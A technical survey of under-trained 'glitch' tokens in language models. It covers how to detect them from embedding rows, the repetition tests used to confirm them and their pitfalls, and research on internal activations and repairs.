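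An auditor cannot conclude from a trained embedding that the developer gave the token a function. An undocumented token with a well-trained embedding may be a hidden control token, or it may have been trained by accident because people often write its name on the web. Accidental training is less likely for a numbered placeholder with an unusual name, though the name could still appear in published tokenizer files or in discussions of them.

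A token's input row can also fail to learn even when the token appears in later training data. Liu and colleagues found this in gated models, such as Mamba, which carry earlier text forward in a running summary. In these models, a near-zero input row can produce an extremely large gradient. Common training software measures the total size of the gradient in 32-bit arithmetic, and a single value above about 1.84 × 10^19 makes the result infinite. The software then divides by infinity, which sets every gradient in the batch to zero without reporting an error, so the row stays near zero.

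When the group trained Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text for 1,000 steps, about 20% of the steps lost their new gradients in this way. The cause was 62 embedding rows, or 0.047% of the vocabulary. Limiting the embedding gradients separately from the rest solved the problem, and each affected row began to grow the first time its token appeared. The median length of these rows rose from below 10^−9 to 0.010, still far short of the usual length of about 1. A few appearances can therefore remove the clearest sign that a token is untrained, even though the token is still poorly trained.

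### What the later layers receive

When an untrained token reaches an untied model, the first layer may receive a random vector of normal length, a shortened one or almost nothing. Moderate shrinkage matters less than it might seem, because most current models rescale vectors before or within each layer. A common method, RMSNorm, divides a vector h of d numbers by

√(‖h‖²/d + ε)

This ε is separate from AdamW's and is often 10^−6. If decay has shortened a row of 4,096 numbers to 5% of its original length of 1.28, RMSNorm restores it to about 71% of the usual scale. The first layer then receives a fairly strong signal in a random direction. For a row of length 10^−12, ε dominates the denominator and the result stays close to zero.

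The effect of a near-zero vector depends on the model's design. In a Transformer, the most common design, attention layers mix in information from earlier positions, weighting each position according to the current vector. When that vector is close to zero, the weights are nearly equal, so the layer adds roughly an average of the earlier text. Liu and colleagues found that this returns the vector at that position to a normal scale within one layer. Later layers then have information about the context but almost none about which token was there. At the start of a sequence, there is no earlier text to mix in unless the software has inserted a beginning-of-text token.

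A gated model can also lose the context. It multiplies the information from earlier text by a factor computed from the current token, and in many of these designs that factor is zero when the input is zero. Nemotron-3-Nano-4B has both gated and attention layers. One untrained token's vector had a length of 6.6 × 10^−36 at the input and only 0.0085 after twelve layers of other kinds, just before the first attention layer. That attention layer raised the length to 7.1.

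To test whether the gate was responsible, Liu and colleagues replaced the first layer's gate values with those for the word "the" and left the token's input vector unchanged. The vector's length after that layer rose from about 2 × 10^−32 to 0.61. This is direct evidence about how near-zero vectors pass through the early layers, but it doesn't cover the full-length random rows of a model like OLMo v1 or the drifted rows of a tied model. For those, the claim that later layers cannot interpret the vector is an inference from the token's absence from the training data. The layers will still process such a vector, and they may treat it much like a trained token if it lies close to that token's embedding.

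## Telling trained from untrained tokens by their embeddings

A token that never appears in the training data ends up with vectors unlike those of ordinary tokens, so anyone with the model's weights can look for the difference. Two researchers came across the first well-known examples in January 2023 while working on another problem.

### The SolidGoldMagikarp tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe a method for finding prompts that make a model produce a chosen output. The method relies on tokens with related meanings having nearby embeddings. To explore this, they sorted the embeddings of GPT-2's vocabulary with k-means, which divides points into clusters and computes the average position, or centroid, of each cluster. Many clusters made sense, but when they looked up the token closest to each centroid, they kept getting the same few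 strings, such as SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan and cloneembedreportprint. These strings were unrelated to the cluster's theme and rarely belonged to the cluster.

Many of these tokens were among the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, which explains why the search kept returning them. The first guess, that they had the shortest vectors in the table, was wrong. A typical embedding lies far from the overall average, in a direction of its own. When k-means averages the members of a cluster, their individual differences partly cancel, so the centroid lies nearer to the overall average than most members do. A token close to the overall average can therefore be the nearest token to many centroids. A reader of the post identified this as hubness, a known effect in high-dimensional data.

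The tokens also caused strange replies. Asked to repeat SolidGoldMagikarp, ChatGPT answered "distribute", and it repeated TheNitromeFan as "182". Rumbelow and Watkins then tried twelve wordings of the same request on an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, which shares GPT-2's vocabulary. The model sometimes claimed not to have heard the user, and at other times it spelled out an unrelated word or insulted the user. Its replies sometimes varied even at temperature 0, a setting at which a model should always choose its most probable token. They guessed that several tokens were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors changed which one the model chose.

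They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, which left a few thousand candidates. A second round with ChatGPT reduced these to 374, of which they judged 133 "truly weird" and the other 241 confused. The confused tokens were mostly word fragments, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT returned as "website". A model can be well trained on such a fragment and still fail to repeat it, because the fragment hardly ever appeared alone in the training data. Failure to repeat a token is therefore weak evidence that the token is under-trained.

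Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the text used to build the vocabulary included material that OpenAI later left out of the training data. Several of the strings are usernames from a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment, so the names would have appeared very often in an unfiltered sample. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* adds evidence that the problem began in pretraining. The responses of GPT-3's instruction-tuned versions to the tokens correlated with those of their base models, closely enough to identify which base model several of the tuned versions came from.

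### Near the centre in one model, far away in another

Distance from the average embedding proved an unreliable test. In a follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins measured it in three models with the same learned vocabulary.

| Model | Distance of typical odd tokens from the average embedding | Mean distance over the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.53 | 3.39 |
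| GPT-J | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 XL | 3.33 | 1.84 |

In GPT-2 XL, the odd tokens were among the farthest from the average embedding, and the closest were common words such as "It" and "That". A search near the average would have found nothing unusual.

A comment on the original post linked the results to GPT-2's tied embeddings. GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output, so training the output also changes the rows of unused tokens. GPT-J has a separate input table. If its unused rows shrank towards zero, and the average embedding is also close to zero, the odd tokens would end up near the average for a different reason than in GPT-2 small. Tying doesn't explain why the two GPT-2 models differ. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the models may have started from different random values, but did not test this.

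### Two scores for ranking tokens

Land and Bartolo replaced the distance from the centre with two scores based on how training treats the input and output tables. For a model with separate tables, they use the length of the input embedding e_i of token i:

s_in(i) = ‖e_i‖

If a token's row in the input embedding table is short, the token probably appeared rarely or never in training. This test can be used without known examples of untrained tokens, but it fails in models whose untrained rows keep a normal length. It worked for GPT-NeoX and Pythia, where the rows of under-trained tokens were short but not close to zero. For the first version of OLMo, Land and Bartolo had to use the output embedding table instead.

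The output score compares directions. An auditor first collects a set R of tokens that are almost certainly untrained, such as numbered placeholders, rows beyond the end of the tokenizer's vocabulary or bytes that never occur in valid text. The average of their output embeddings u_i is the reference vector:

u_ref = (1/|R|) Σ_{i∈R} u_i

The score of every other token is its cosine distance from that reference:

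s_out(i) = 1 − (u_i · u_ref) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_ref‖)

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Untrained tokens should have a distance close to 0, because training pushes their output rows in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo suggest that this shared direction lets the model give very low scores to all tokens that are never correct. They use s_out to choose candidates in models with tied embeddings, where the length of the input embedding is not informative.

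One possible complication is that all the rows in a table may share a large common component. The Gemma models, for example, have very similar rows. Adding the same vector c to every output embedding doesn't change the model's predictions:

exp((u_v + c) · h) / Σ_w exp((u_w + c) · h) = exp(u_v · h) / Σ_w exp(u_w · h)

The factor exp(c · h) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. But the cosine distances do change, because a large c makes all the rows point in roughly the same direction. Land and Bartolo tried two corrections, subtracting the average row and removing the direction in which the rows vary most. In Gemma 2B, the uncorrected score led to 3,161 confirmed tokens, compared with 3,310 and 2,889 for the corrected versions. Neither correction consistently improved the results across seven models, so they kept the simpler formula.

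### Checking the candidates with prompts

The scores rank tokens but don't provide a cutoff for which ones are under-trained. Land and Bartolo therefore take the 2% of tokens whose scores most strongly suggest under-training and test whether the model can produce them. They exclude unreachable tokens and tokens that hold only part of a character, since neither kind can be placed reliably in a text prompt.

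Each candidate goes into three repetitive prompts. The first shows a device that copies its input, with many identical examples, and stops where the next copy should begin. Another asks what the token means, in a format where the answer starts by quoting it. The third simply repeats the token over and over. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and the researchers record the highest probability that it gives to the candidate at any of those nine positions:

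M(i) = max p(i)

They count the token as confirmed if M(i) is below 1%. An ordinary token should easily exceed this threshold, because the prompts make copying the obvious continuation. The small differences in spacing and quotation marks matter because a model might otherwise output a near-identical token, such as the same word without a leading space.

OLMo v1.7 allowed a stronger check, because its developers could supply counts of how often each token appeared in the training data. All the scores correlated strongly with these counts, across ten orders of magnitude. The researchers also ran the prompts on the whole vocabulary:

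| Tokens tested in OLMo v1.7 | Number tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious 2% by input length | 993 | 175 |
| All testable tokens | 49,575 | 191 |

Testing only the top 2% of the vocabulary found 92% of the tokens that the full test found. Of the other 48,582 tokens, only 16 met the same standard, or about one in 3,000. The agreement with the training counts matters more than the 92% figure, because two tests of a model's weights and behaviour could agree with each other and both be wrong about its training data. Here the data were available for comparison.

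The prompts can still misclassify tokens in both directions. A model strongly biased towards English may translate a foreign word instead of copying it, which makes a familiar token look under-trained. Conversely, some tokens that the model can copy after many examples still cause errors in ordinary use. Land and Bartolo say that the embedding scores sometimes predict such errors better than their prompts do.

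### What the 2024 counts depend on

All of the following counts come from Land and Bartolo and date from 2024, so they describe models that newer releases have since replaced.

| Model | Embeddings | Candidates tested | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Tied | 999 | 67 | 7% |
| GPT-J 6B | Separate | 999 | 200 | 20% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Separate | 993 | 10 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | Separate | 2,540 | 462 | 18% |
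| Qwen1.5 32B | Separate | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% |
| Gemma 2B | Tied | 5,117 | 3,161 | 62% |
| Gemma 7B | Tied | 5,117 | 800 | 16% |

The number of glitch tokens seems to depend heavily on how closely the tokenizer's training data matches the model's. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it has three times as many confirmed glitch tokens as GPT-2 XL. SolidGoldMagikarp is confirmed for GPT-J but not for GPT-2. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer was built from the model's own training dataset, has only 10 confirmed glitch tokens. When OLMo reused that tokenizer with different data, the number rose to 175. Glitch tokens found in one model are therefore only candidates in another, even if the two share a tokenizer.

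Four times as many tokens met the standard in Gemma 2B as in Gemma 7B, although the models have the same vocabulary. Their training may have differed, but a smaller model may also be worse at copying unusual strings, in which case the prompts partly measure copying ability. For Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the candidates (83%) met the standard. With a share that high, the 2% limit probably excluded other under-trained tokens, so the true number is probably higher.

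A token's vectors can also depend on when it was added to the vocabulary. Rakuten 7B is a Mistral model with Japanese tokens added to its vocabulary and further training. On a plot of the two scores, the added tokens form a separate cluster. It is therefore safer to compare a suspicious special token with others added at the same time than with the whole vocabulary.

### Dummy tokens as a control

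The output score is reliable only if the reference tokens are untrained. In a study of reserved tokens, this assumption can be circular, because the numbered placeholders used as the reference are also the tokens being tested. One trained token among MiniCPM5-2B's 478 placeholders would have only about 0.2% of the weight in the average, but in a set of five it would have 20%.

Developers can avoid the problem by adding dummy tokens that they know never occur in the training data. Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025) did this in *MUTANT*, which compared two ways of building a vocabulary for Indian languages. They averaged the embeddings of a few dummy tokens and looked for the tokens nearest to that average by cosine distance. Their models had about a billion parameters and tied embeddings, the design in which such a reference vector is most useful.

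The two tokenizers shared the first 180,000 of their 200,000 entries. The last 20,000 were ordinary subwords in one and frequent phrases of several words in the other. Rana and colleagues took between 10 and 400 of the tokens nearest to the dummies and counted how many came from those last 20,000 entries. The tokenizer with phrases had far fewer. They concluded that a vocabulary of only subwords wastes more of its final entries on strings the model rarely sees.

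This count is less direct than the one for OLMo. It includes the 400 nearest tokens regardless of how many are under-trained, and the comparison relied on distance alone, without the repetition prompts. The dummies are a better control than placeholders of unknown history, but nobody can add them to another developer's finished model. An outside auditor can instead use the bytes that never occur in valid text, or rows with no tokenizer entry, as the reference and leave the named placeholders out of that reference.

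### Searching by cluster or by uncertainty

Other search tools are designed mainly to find tokens that cause erratic behaviour, whatever their training history. GlitchHunter, from 2024, links tokens to their neighbours in embedding space, divides the graph into clusters and repeatedly tests samples to find the clusters that contain glitch tokens. This method relies on the observation, also made earlier by Rumbelow and Watkins, that glitch tokens tend to lie close together.

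GlitchMiner looks for tokens that leave the model unsure what to output when it should repeat them. It measures this uncertainty by the entropy of the model's prediction:

H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. GlitchMiner uses gradients to estimate which nearby tokens would raise the entropy, then tests them. Neither tool needs a reference set of untrained tokens, but both need access to the model's internals. *AnomaLLMy* (2024) looked for such tokens in GPT-4 but could not use its embeddings because OpenAI has not published them.

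A search guided by the model's behaviour may well find glitch tokens better than a fixed cutoff on row length, but it is less suitable for auditing reserved tokens. A model may be unable to repeat a control token that appeared billions of times in its training data, so a behavioural search can group that token with a placeholder that never appeared there.

### Looking for reserved tokens that did receive training

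An auditor can also use the scores to look for trained tokens among the spare ones. Most spare tokens should be untrained and have similar scores, so one with a clearly different score is worth investigating. In AI21's Jamba v0.1, Land and Bartolo found 1,542 untrained special tokens and only one, startoftext, that showed signs of training.

Across the prompts, the model gave startoftext a probability of at most about 10^−8. The 1% rule would therefore class the token as severely under-trained, yet its embedding showed that it was present in the training data. Both results make sense if the token appears only at the start of documents. The model would then receive it constantly as input but never be trained to predict it, so only its input embedding would look trained.

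The same reasoning gives four possible combinations in a model with separate tables. The last column is an inference from how gradients reach the two tables, and this published example covers only an input-only token.

| Input embedding | Output embedding | Likely history |
|---|---|---|
| Looks untrained | Looks untrained | The token never appeared |
| Looks trained | Looks trained | The model read the token and learned to predict it |
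| Looks trained | Looks untrained | The model read the token but never had to predict it |
| Looks untrained | Looks trained | The model learned to output the token but never read it, as with a marker that always ends a training example |

An auditor who checks only the output embedding table could miss a control token that developers use to pass information into the model, such as a marker for the user's turn. A tied model uses the same row for a token's input and output embeddings, so an auditor cannot compare the two.

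A row can also look trained without having received any training. Developers who extend a vocabulary sometimes build the new rows from existing ones. When Rana and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B a new tokenizer, they set the embedding of each new token to the average of the k pieces into which the old tokenizer split it:

e_new = (1/k) Σ_{j=1}^{k} e_j

A new token's embedding row that starts as the average of the existing rows can have considerable length before any training. If the developer published the original model, an auditor can compute that average and check whether the row has moved away from it.

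Comparing a base model with its chat version can help identify tokens that appeared in the fine-tuning data. Weight decay can shorten an untied input row but not change its direction, so a change of direction larger than rounding error indicates that the token was in that data. The comparison also narrows down when the token was trained, which is not possible with a single set of weights. It would be a useful test for the chat tags in Kimi-Linear-48B-Base, whose near-zero rows suggest that they were not in the base model's training data.

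### Short and long vectors in gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss has separate input and output embedding tables, so the length of a token's input row is a suitable measure of whether the token was trained. About 936 rows have lengths around 2, while the longest rows for English tokens exceed 200. These short rows belong to reserved special tokens, 13 single-byte tokens and one odd sequence of bytes. Eleven of the single bytes never occur in valid text, which supports the view that the tokens in this group are untrained.

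Subtracting the 14 byte tokens from the count of 936 leaves about 920 reserved tokens, but the vocabulary has 1,081 numbered placeholders. The other 160 or so may have longer rows, or the count may have used a cutoff that excluded some rows with nearly the same length. Listing the length of every placeholder's row would settle this. The six placeholders whose IDs fall among the working control tokens would be the first to check.

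Weight decay may not explain the short rows, so their length does not reliably show how long training lasted. Developers often exempt embeddings from decay, and OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss does not give the setting. The rows may have started at this length. A row in gpt-oss has 2,880 numbers, and random values with a standard deviation of 0.037 would give it a length of about 2, since 0.037 × √2,880 ≈ 2.0.

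The objection invalidates the estimate of training time but not the classification. Whether the rows shrank to a length of 2 or started there, they form a separate group that includes the rows for bytes that cannot appear in valid text. Using a fixed threshold such as one millionth works for OLMoE but would miss all of these rows.

The longest rows for tokens outside the basic Latin alphabet include Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites and several words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. Their lengths are mostly between 195 and 214, not far below the longest English row, for "accordingly", at 247. If these tokens were merely unused, their rows should resemble those of the reserved tokens.

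In a translation test on 49 of the Chinese tokens, with four attempts at each, gpt-oss-120b identified the language and meaning correctly every time for 10 tokens and not once for 26. OpenAI's models were more likely to recognise phrases with more search hits on GitHub, with a rank correlation of 0.448. This is consistent with some of the phrases having come from code repositories, but phrases with more GitHub hits may just be more common on the web in general.

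The cause of the long rows is unknown. All 49 tokens had long rows, but the model understood only some of them, so a long row does not guarantee that a model has learned what a token means. The short rows are better evidence that tokens are untrained, because those tokens also share an obvious reason for being absent from the training data.

The main limit of these methods is that they measure whether a token was trained, not what it was for. A placeholder with a well-trained input row could mark a tool's output, identify a private data source or be left over from an abandoned experiment. It could also have been trained by accident, as the "mask" token apparently was in several models. If its vector is close to that of a known control token, the two may have similar roles, but distance alone cannot confirm this. Finding out what the placeholder does requires comparing the model's output with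 and without the placeholder's ID in the input.

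## How models behave when given untrained tokens

The usual test of how a token affects a model's output is to ask the model to repeat it. A model can easily repeat "table", but when asked to repeat a token that rarely appeared in its training data, it may output another word, a row of symbols or nothing. The test works on both closed and open models, and it takes little enough compute to run on a whole vocabulary. However, a model can also fail the test for reasons unrelated to a lack of training on the token.

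### What the repetition test measures

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an early survey of seven models and 182,517 vocabulary entries. They asked each model to repeat a token, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and give its length. They counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks, and found 7,895. The most common symptoms were spelling mistakes and random characters.

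Spelling a token or counting its letters is harder than repeating it, because the model receives only an ID and needs to have learned which letters it stands for. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3-0324, which spelled "ispiele" as "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". "ispiele" is the end of "Beispiele", the German word for "examples", so the model had probably learned what the fragment means but not how to spell it.

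Recent counts show how much the extra tasks matter. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, ran all three on the full vocabularies of ten open-weight models, including these five:

| Model | Vocabulary | Failed repetition | Failed any of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 11,733 | 22,026 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 10,049 | 15,878 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 23,464 | 48,287 |
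| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 21,740 | 36,045 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 | 29,451 |

The smaller Gemma model failed on 8% more tokens than the larger one when asked to repeat them, and on 34% more when the tests also included spelling and counting. The two models have the same vocabulary, so many of the additional failures probably occurred because the smaller model is worse at spelling and counting.

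Even when the only task is to repeat a token, the wording of the request makes a large difference. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7b-chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens and recorded 6,425 failures. Fan and colleagues gave the same model almost the same request, but supplied the opening words of the answer and left out 229 special, undecodable or unreachable tokens. They recorded 4,743 failures, which is 1,682 fewer. The omitted tokens account for at most 229 of these, so the result for at least 1,453 tokens changed with the prompt or the scoring.

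Land and Bartolo used prompts with many examples of correct copying and confirmed only 20 under-trained tokens in the base version of the same model. They tested just 639 candidates and required a probability below 1%, so the counts are not directly comparable. But a gap this wide suggests that the model can copy most of the 4,743 tokens when the task is clear enough, and that few of them are likely to be untrained.

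### Spaces, refusals and missing markers

Many vocabularies have separate entries for a word with and without a leading space. DeepSeek's chat website strips spaces from the ends of a message, so a user who types a token that begins with a space unknowingly tests a different token. Land and Bartolo noticed that models also often drop a leading space after a quotation mark in their replies, even for ordinary tokens, which a strict comparison would count as a failure.

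The text before a string can change how the tokenizer splits it. The vocabulary that OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 includes tokens that begin with a punctuation mark, such as "$PostalCodesNL". If the prompt has a space before the dollar sign, the tokenizer splits the string differently and the model does not receive the token ID being tested.

Some failures to repeat a token come from the model's habits. It may refuse to repeat a slur that appeared thousands of times in its training data, or put a backslash before a character that has a special meaning in code. Li and colleagues reduced refusals by starting the model's answer with words such as "Of course!". Researchers have to filter out the backslashes afterwards, usually by hand.

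Special tokens are even harder to test, because a person who sends one as text may not control the tokenizer. The server might convert the string to the reserved ID, split it into ordinary subwords or delete it. If the model repeats the string perfectly, it may have received only subwords, in which case the test doesn't show how it responds to the special token. Serving software also commonly removes special tokens from the visible reply, so a reply that looks empty may contain a control token. A researcher with the weights can avoid both problems by inserting the ID directly and reading the output as IDs.

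Most large studies leave special tokens out. Fan and colleagues remove them before testing, along with unreachable tokens, and Land and Bartolo list them separately. The published failure counts therefore mainly describe ordinary subwords, and there is much less evidence about reserved tokens. Where researchers do test every entry, the results can be hard to interpret. For example, the Qwen3.8 total in the table equals the model's number of embedding rows, 243 of which have no string to repeat.

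### A sweep of DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The most detailed public account of special tokens in a large open-weight chat model is informal. In January 2025, one investigator spent about a day testing DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built by training V3 further. From a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries, the investigator removed those that were Chinese, held only part of a character, or contained other nonstandard characters, which left 70,698.

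The investigator sent each remaining token to V3 twice through DeepSeek's API, asking the model once to repeat the string and once to say it exactly as written. A program saved the replies that differed from the input. The investigator then discarded uninteresting differences by hand, such as added backslashes, changed spaces and refusals to repeat slurs, and sorted the rest into rough groups.

The simplest group consisted of word fragments. V3 returned "reeNode" as "TreeNode" and "etheless" as "theless" or "nonetheless". ChatGPT similarly returned "bsite" as "website", and the results from both models are equally weak evidence of missing training.

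V3 sometimes returned the Cebuano word "kasarangang", which means "moderate", as "temperature" or the symbol for degrees Celsius. The investigator thinks this is because Cebuano Wikipedia often uses the word when describing temperatures. If so, the model had learned the subject of those articles but not the word itself.

Other tokens seemed to have almost no meaning of their own. When the investigator asked who "John Nameeee" was, V3 gave answers about John McCain and John the Baptist, among others. It once treated "Nameeee plus Nameeee" as "one plus one". For tokens such as "referentziak" and "Kapunoang", the model usually produced a random word that suited the context, a copy of the previous word, or nothing.

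This is roughly what one would expect from the near-zero input vectors that Liu and colleagues studied, which leave the later layers with the context but not the token's identity. The sweep did not measure embeddings, so this explanation is untested for DeepSeek. Fan and colleagues later found that DeepSeek-V3-0324 gave the length of the nine-letter string "Kapunoang" as 3, which shows that the problem with this token was not a one-off.

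The investigator also tried five of DeepSeek's special tokens: padding, the markers for the start and end of a sentence, and the markers for the start and end of a reasoning passage. Most behaved like the blank tokens, and the model inferred a meaning for them from context. DeepSeek uses several of these markers to format ordinary conversations, so behaving like a blank token doesn't reliably show that a token is untrained.

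The two reasoning markers had odd effects only with R1 switched on. V3 treated the end-of-thinking marker as an ordinary string. R1's extra training may have given the marker its effect, or the two services may have encoded it differently. It is impossible to tell which from the replies alone, because they don't show which token IDs the model received.

R1 also sometimes treated ordinary glitch tokens as the end-of-thinking marker. When one of these tokens was the whole message, R1 sometimes stopped reasoning at once, though its answer still related to the token. At other times, it answered a very specific arithmetic question that nobody had asked. In one conversation, V3 had already identified the end-of-thinking marker before the investigator switched to R1. R1 then recognised the marker, tried to end reasoning that had already ended, and kept replying to itself.

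When special tokens made up most of the conversation, the model stopped responding as an assistant and continued text much as a base model would. When asked about itself afterwards, it gave confused answers. The investigator at first saw this only with special tokens, but later produced it with shorter inputs made of ordinary glitch tokens. The cause may therefore be unfamiliar input in general, and the sweep does not show that the special tokens have a function of their own.

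All of these findings are anecdotal. Two requests per token were enough to find candidates but too few to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, and the later exploration had no fixed number of repeats. One striking output could not be reproduced. Both models also fell into endless repetition in conversations without any glitch tokens, so a loop is not evidence that a glitch token caused it. The filter removed about 57,000 entries, including the Chinese ones. The investigator did not run the same prompts on another developer's model.

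### What outputs reveal about closed models

Repetition failures can identify parts of a vocabulary that a company has not published. In 2024, Land and Bartolo tested closed models by asking them to reformat a list of "passwords" in Python code without changing any value. Each password contained a suspicious token, often after an ordinary prefix so that the password didn't begin with a space. They found that this request produced fewer false failures than other formats, probably because it makes clear that the values must be copied exactly.

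Mistral's medium model could not copy strings that are under-trained in Llama 2. This is consistent with a leaked early version, which had already suggested that Mistral derived the model from Llama 2 70B. Mistral's large model failed on tokens typical of the company's smaller open models. It also occasionally produced control_331, a placeholder that later appeared in the tokenizer of Mixtral 8x22B.

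control_331 could plausibly have appeared in the output even if Mistral had never trained it for anything. Untrained tokens tend to have similar rows in the output matrix, so a model copying an under-trained token could give a high score to an unused placeholder with a similar row. The token could also have a hidden function.

Land and Bartolo looked for untrained tokens in Claude 2 using a tokenizer that Anthropic had published in its developer tools. They picked long tokens contained in even longer ones, since the shorter string may rarely occur alone. For instance, "CandidateFaciNum" is part of "iCandidateFaciNum". Some candidates caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which apparently had a different tokenizer.

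OpenAI's tokenizers were public, and open-weight models with related vocabularies provided a list of candidate untrained tokens. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o failed on many of them. Some replies contained invented strings, which the models then could not distinguish from the original tokens. GPT-4o's new vocabulary had its own problem tokens, including phrases from Chinese advertisements and one Chinese character that appeared to make the model end its output.

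Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the individual strings are mainly of historical interest. Tang and colleagues report that the problem has continued, citing user reports from 2026 about GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

### What differs inside the model

With open weights, researchers can look for where a model starts to process a problem token differently from a normal one. Zhang and colleagues built a tool, GlitchProber, to do this. They took the 6,425 tokens that Llama-2-7b-chat had failed to repeat and an equal number of randomly chosen tokens that it had repeated correctly, then recorded the model's internal values as it processed the repetition prompt for each token.

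They recorded two kinds of values. The attention pattern is a set of weights between 0 and 1 that determine how much each earlier position contributes to the current one. The other values come from the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every position separately. For an input vector x, its output is

MLP(x) = (σ(xW_1) ⊙ xW_2) W_3

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. Zhang and colleagues call σ(xW_1) the gate and xW_2 the data, because the gate controls how much of the data passes through.

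The MLP values of normal tokens formed a fairly compact cluster, while those of the failed tokens were widely scattered. Attention weights also differed, at least in some heads. In an example from Qwen-7B-Chat, they were mostly below 0.2 for normal tokens and between 0.8 and 1 for failed ones. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, they were typically about 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for failed ones. The differences in Llama 2 were greatest in layers 19 to 31, close to the output.

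Fan and colleagues measured more components in the Mistral model and found the same increase with depth. They also found that the two groups differed much more in the MLP's gate and data values than in the attention output, and they suggest that the MLP amplifies the difference.

These measurements are correlations with at least two alternative explanations. The normal tokens matched the failed ones in number but not in frequency, language or length, so some of the difference may be common to rare or foreign words in general. The layer where the difference peaks is also hard to interpret, because distances between raw activations grow if the activations get larger in later layers. A difference that peaks near the output could therefore have started with the embedding.

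GlitchProber's detection results suggest that the internal signal is only moderately specific. The tool trains a classifier on 10% of the vocabulary and uses it to screen the rest. Across five models, it found 64% of the failed tokens, compared with 27% for GlitchHunter, the clustering tool of Li and colleagues. Its precision was perfect only because it puts every token the classifier flags through the repetition test again before reporting it. Without that step, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.42 and 0.61 depending on the model.

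High predictive entropy also correlates with the failure, and GlitchMiner uses it to guide its search. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, 2026) reports that the search works efficiently in ten models from five families, but entropy doesn't explain where the failure began.

None of these studies takes a token known to be untrained and traces its effect from the embedding to the output. Liu and colleagues come closer by measuring near-zero vectors in Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, but they were studying why training stalled and did not trace how the vectors affected the model's replies.

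### Changing the activations

An intervention gives stronger evidence than a comparison because it shows whether changing one thing changes the output. Zhang and colleagues looked for MLP neurons in the later layers that were active for more than 99% of normal tokens, and others that were active for none. The researchers then increased the first group's activity and reduced the second's while the model processed a failed token.

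This corrected the repetition of 50.06% of failed tokens on average across five models. A baseline that changed the same neurons by fixed amounts, instead of amounts calculated for each model, corrected 36.79%. Using calculated amounts raised the rate from 13% to 38% in Mistral, but only from 59% to 63% in Llama 2.

The result shows that late MLP activations affect whether the model repeats the token. It doesn't show that the fault starts there, since a change near the output can compensate for earlier damage. The neurons also seem to matter for other tasks. When Fan and colleagues tested the repair, Yi-6B-Chat's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 41% to 11%, although the other four models' scores changed by less than two points.

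Fan and colleagues instead trained small additional matrices in the same late MLP layers, which are active only when the input contains a known glitch token. With these matrices, the same five models correctly repeated an average of 86.88% of the tokens they had failed on. This result is weaker evidence about the cause, because the researchers trained the matrices on the same tokens with their correct answers.

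The repair does indicate, however, that information about which token Llama 2 has read usually survives to layer 19. The new matrices begin at that layer, and everything before it is unchanged. If two failed tokens had produced identical activations up to that point, the repaired model could not have repeated both correctly. It repeated 4,210 of 4,743 tokens correctly, so it could evidently distinguish most of them. This again suggests that they were under-trained or simply awkward to repeat.

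### Changing the token while keeping the text

The clearest test changes only the token IDs, keeping the model and text the same. Li and colleagues give an example that comes close. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answered correctly about the game studio Nitrome when the question contained "The Nitrome". Without the space, the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry dishes. Because the text also changed, the example can't fully isolate the effect of the token ID.

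Tang and colleagues removed this ambiguity in *GlitchPatch*. For each failed token, they searched for a sequence of well-behaved tokens that decodes to exactly the same bytes. If T(x) is the usual list of IDs for text x, R replaces the failed tokens, and D converts IDs back to text, the method requires

D(R(T(x))) = D(T(x))

The replacement corrected an average of 85.10% of the failed tokens across the ten models, with a range of 80.50% to 91.04%. The text and the weights did not change, so for the corrected tokens the failure depended on the original ID, not on any difficulty with the string itself.

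The high rate is partly due to the search. Tang and colleagues tried up to eight candidate sequences per token and chose the best using different prompts from those in the final test. Simply splitting each token into the two pieces the tokenizer had built it from corrected 38% to 44% in three models. This is a fairer estimate of the effect of changing the IDs without optimisation, and it is still substantial.

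The text after the token also became easier to predict, with loss on the next 32 tokens falling by an average of 3.8%. This shows that a problem token affects more than the model's ability to repeat it. The effect on nearby words seems small, because when the researchers asked about normal tokens next to the replaced one, accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

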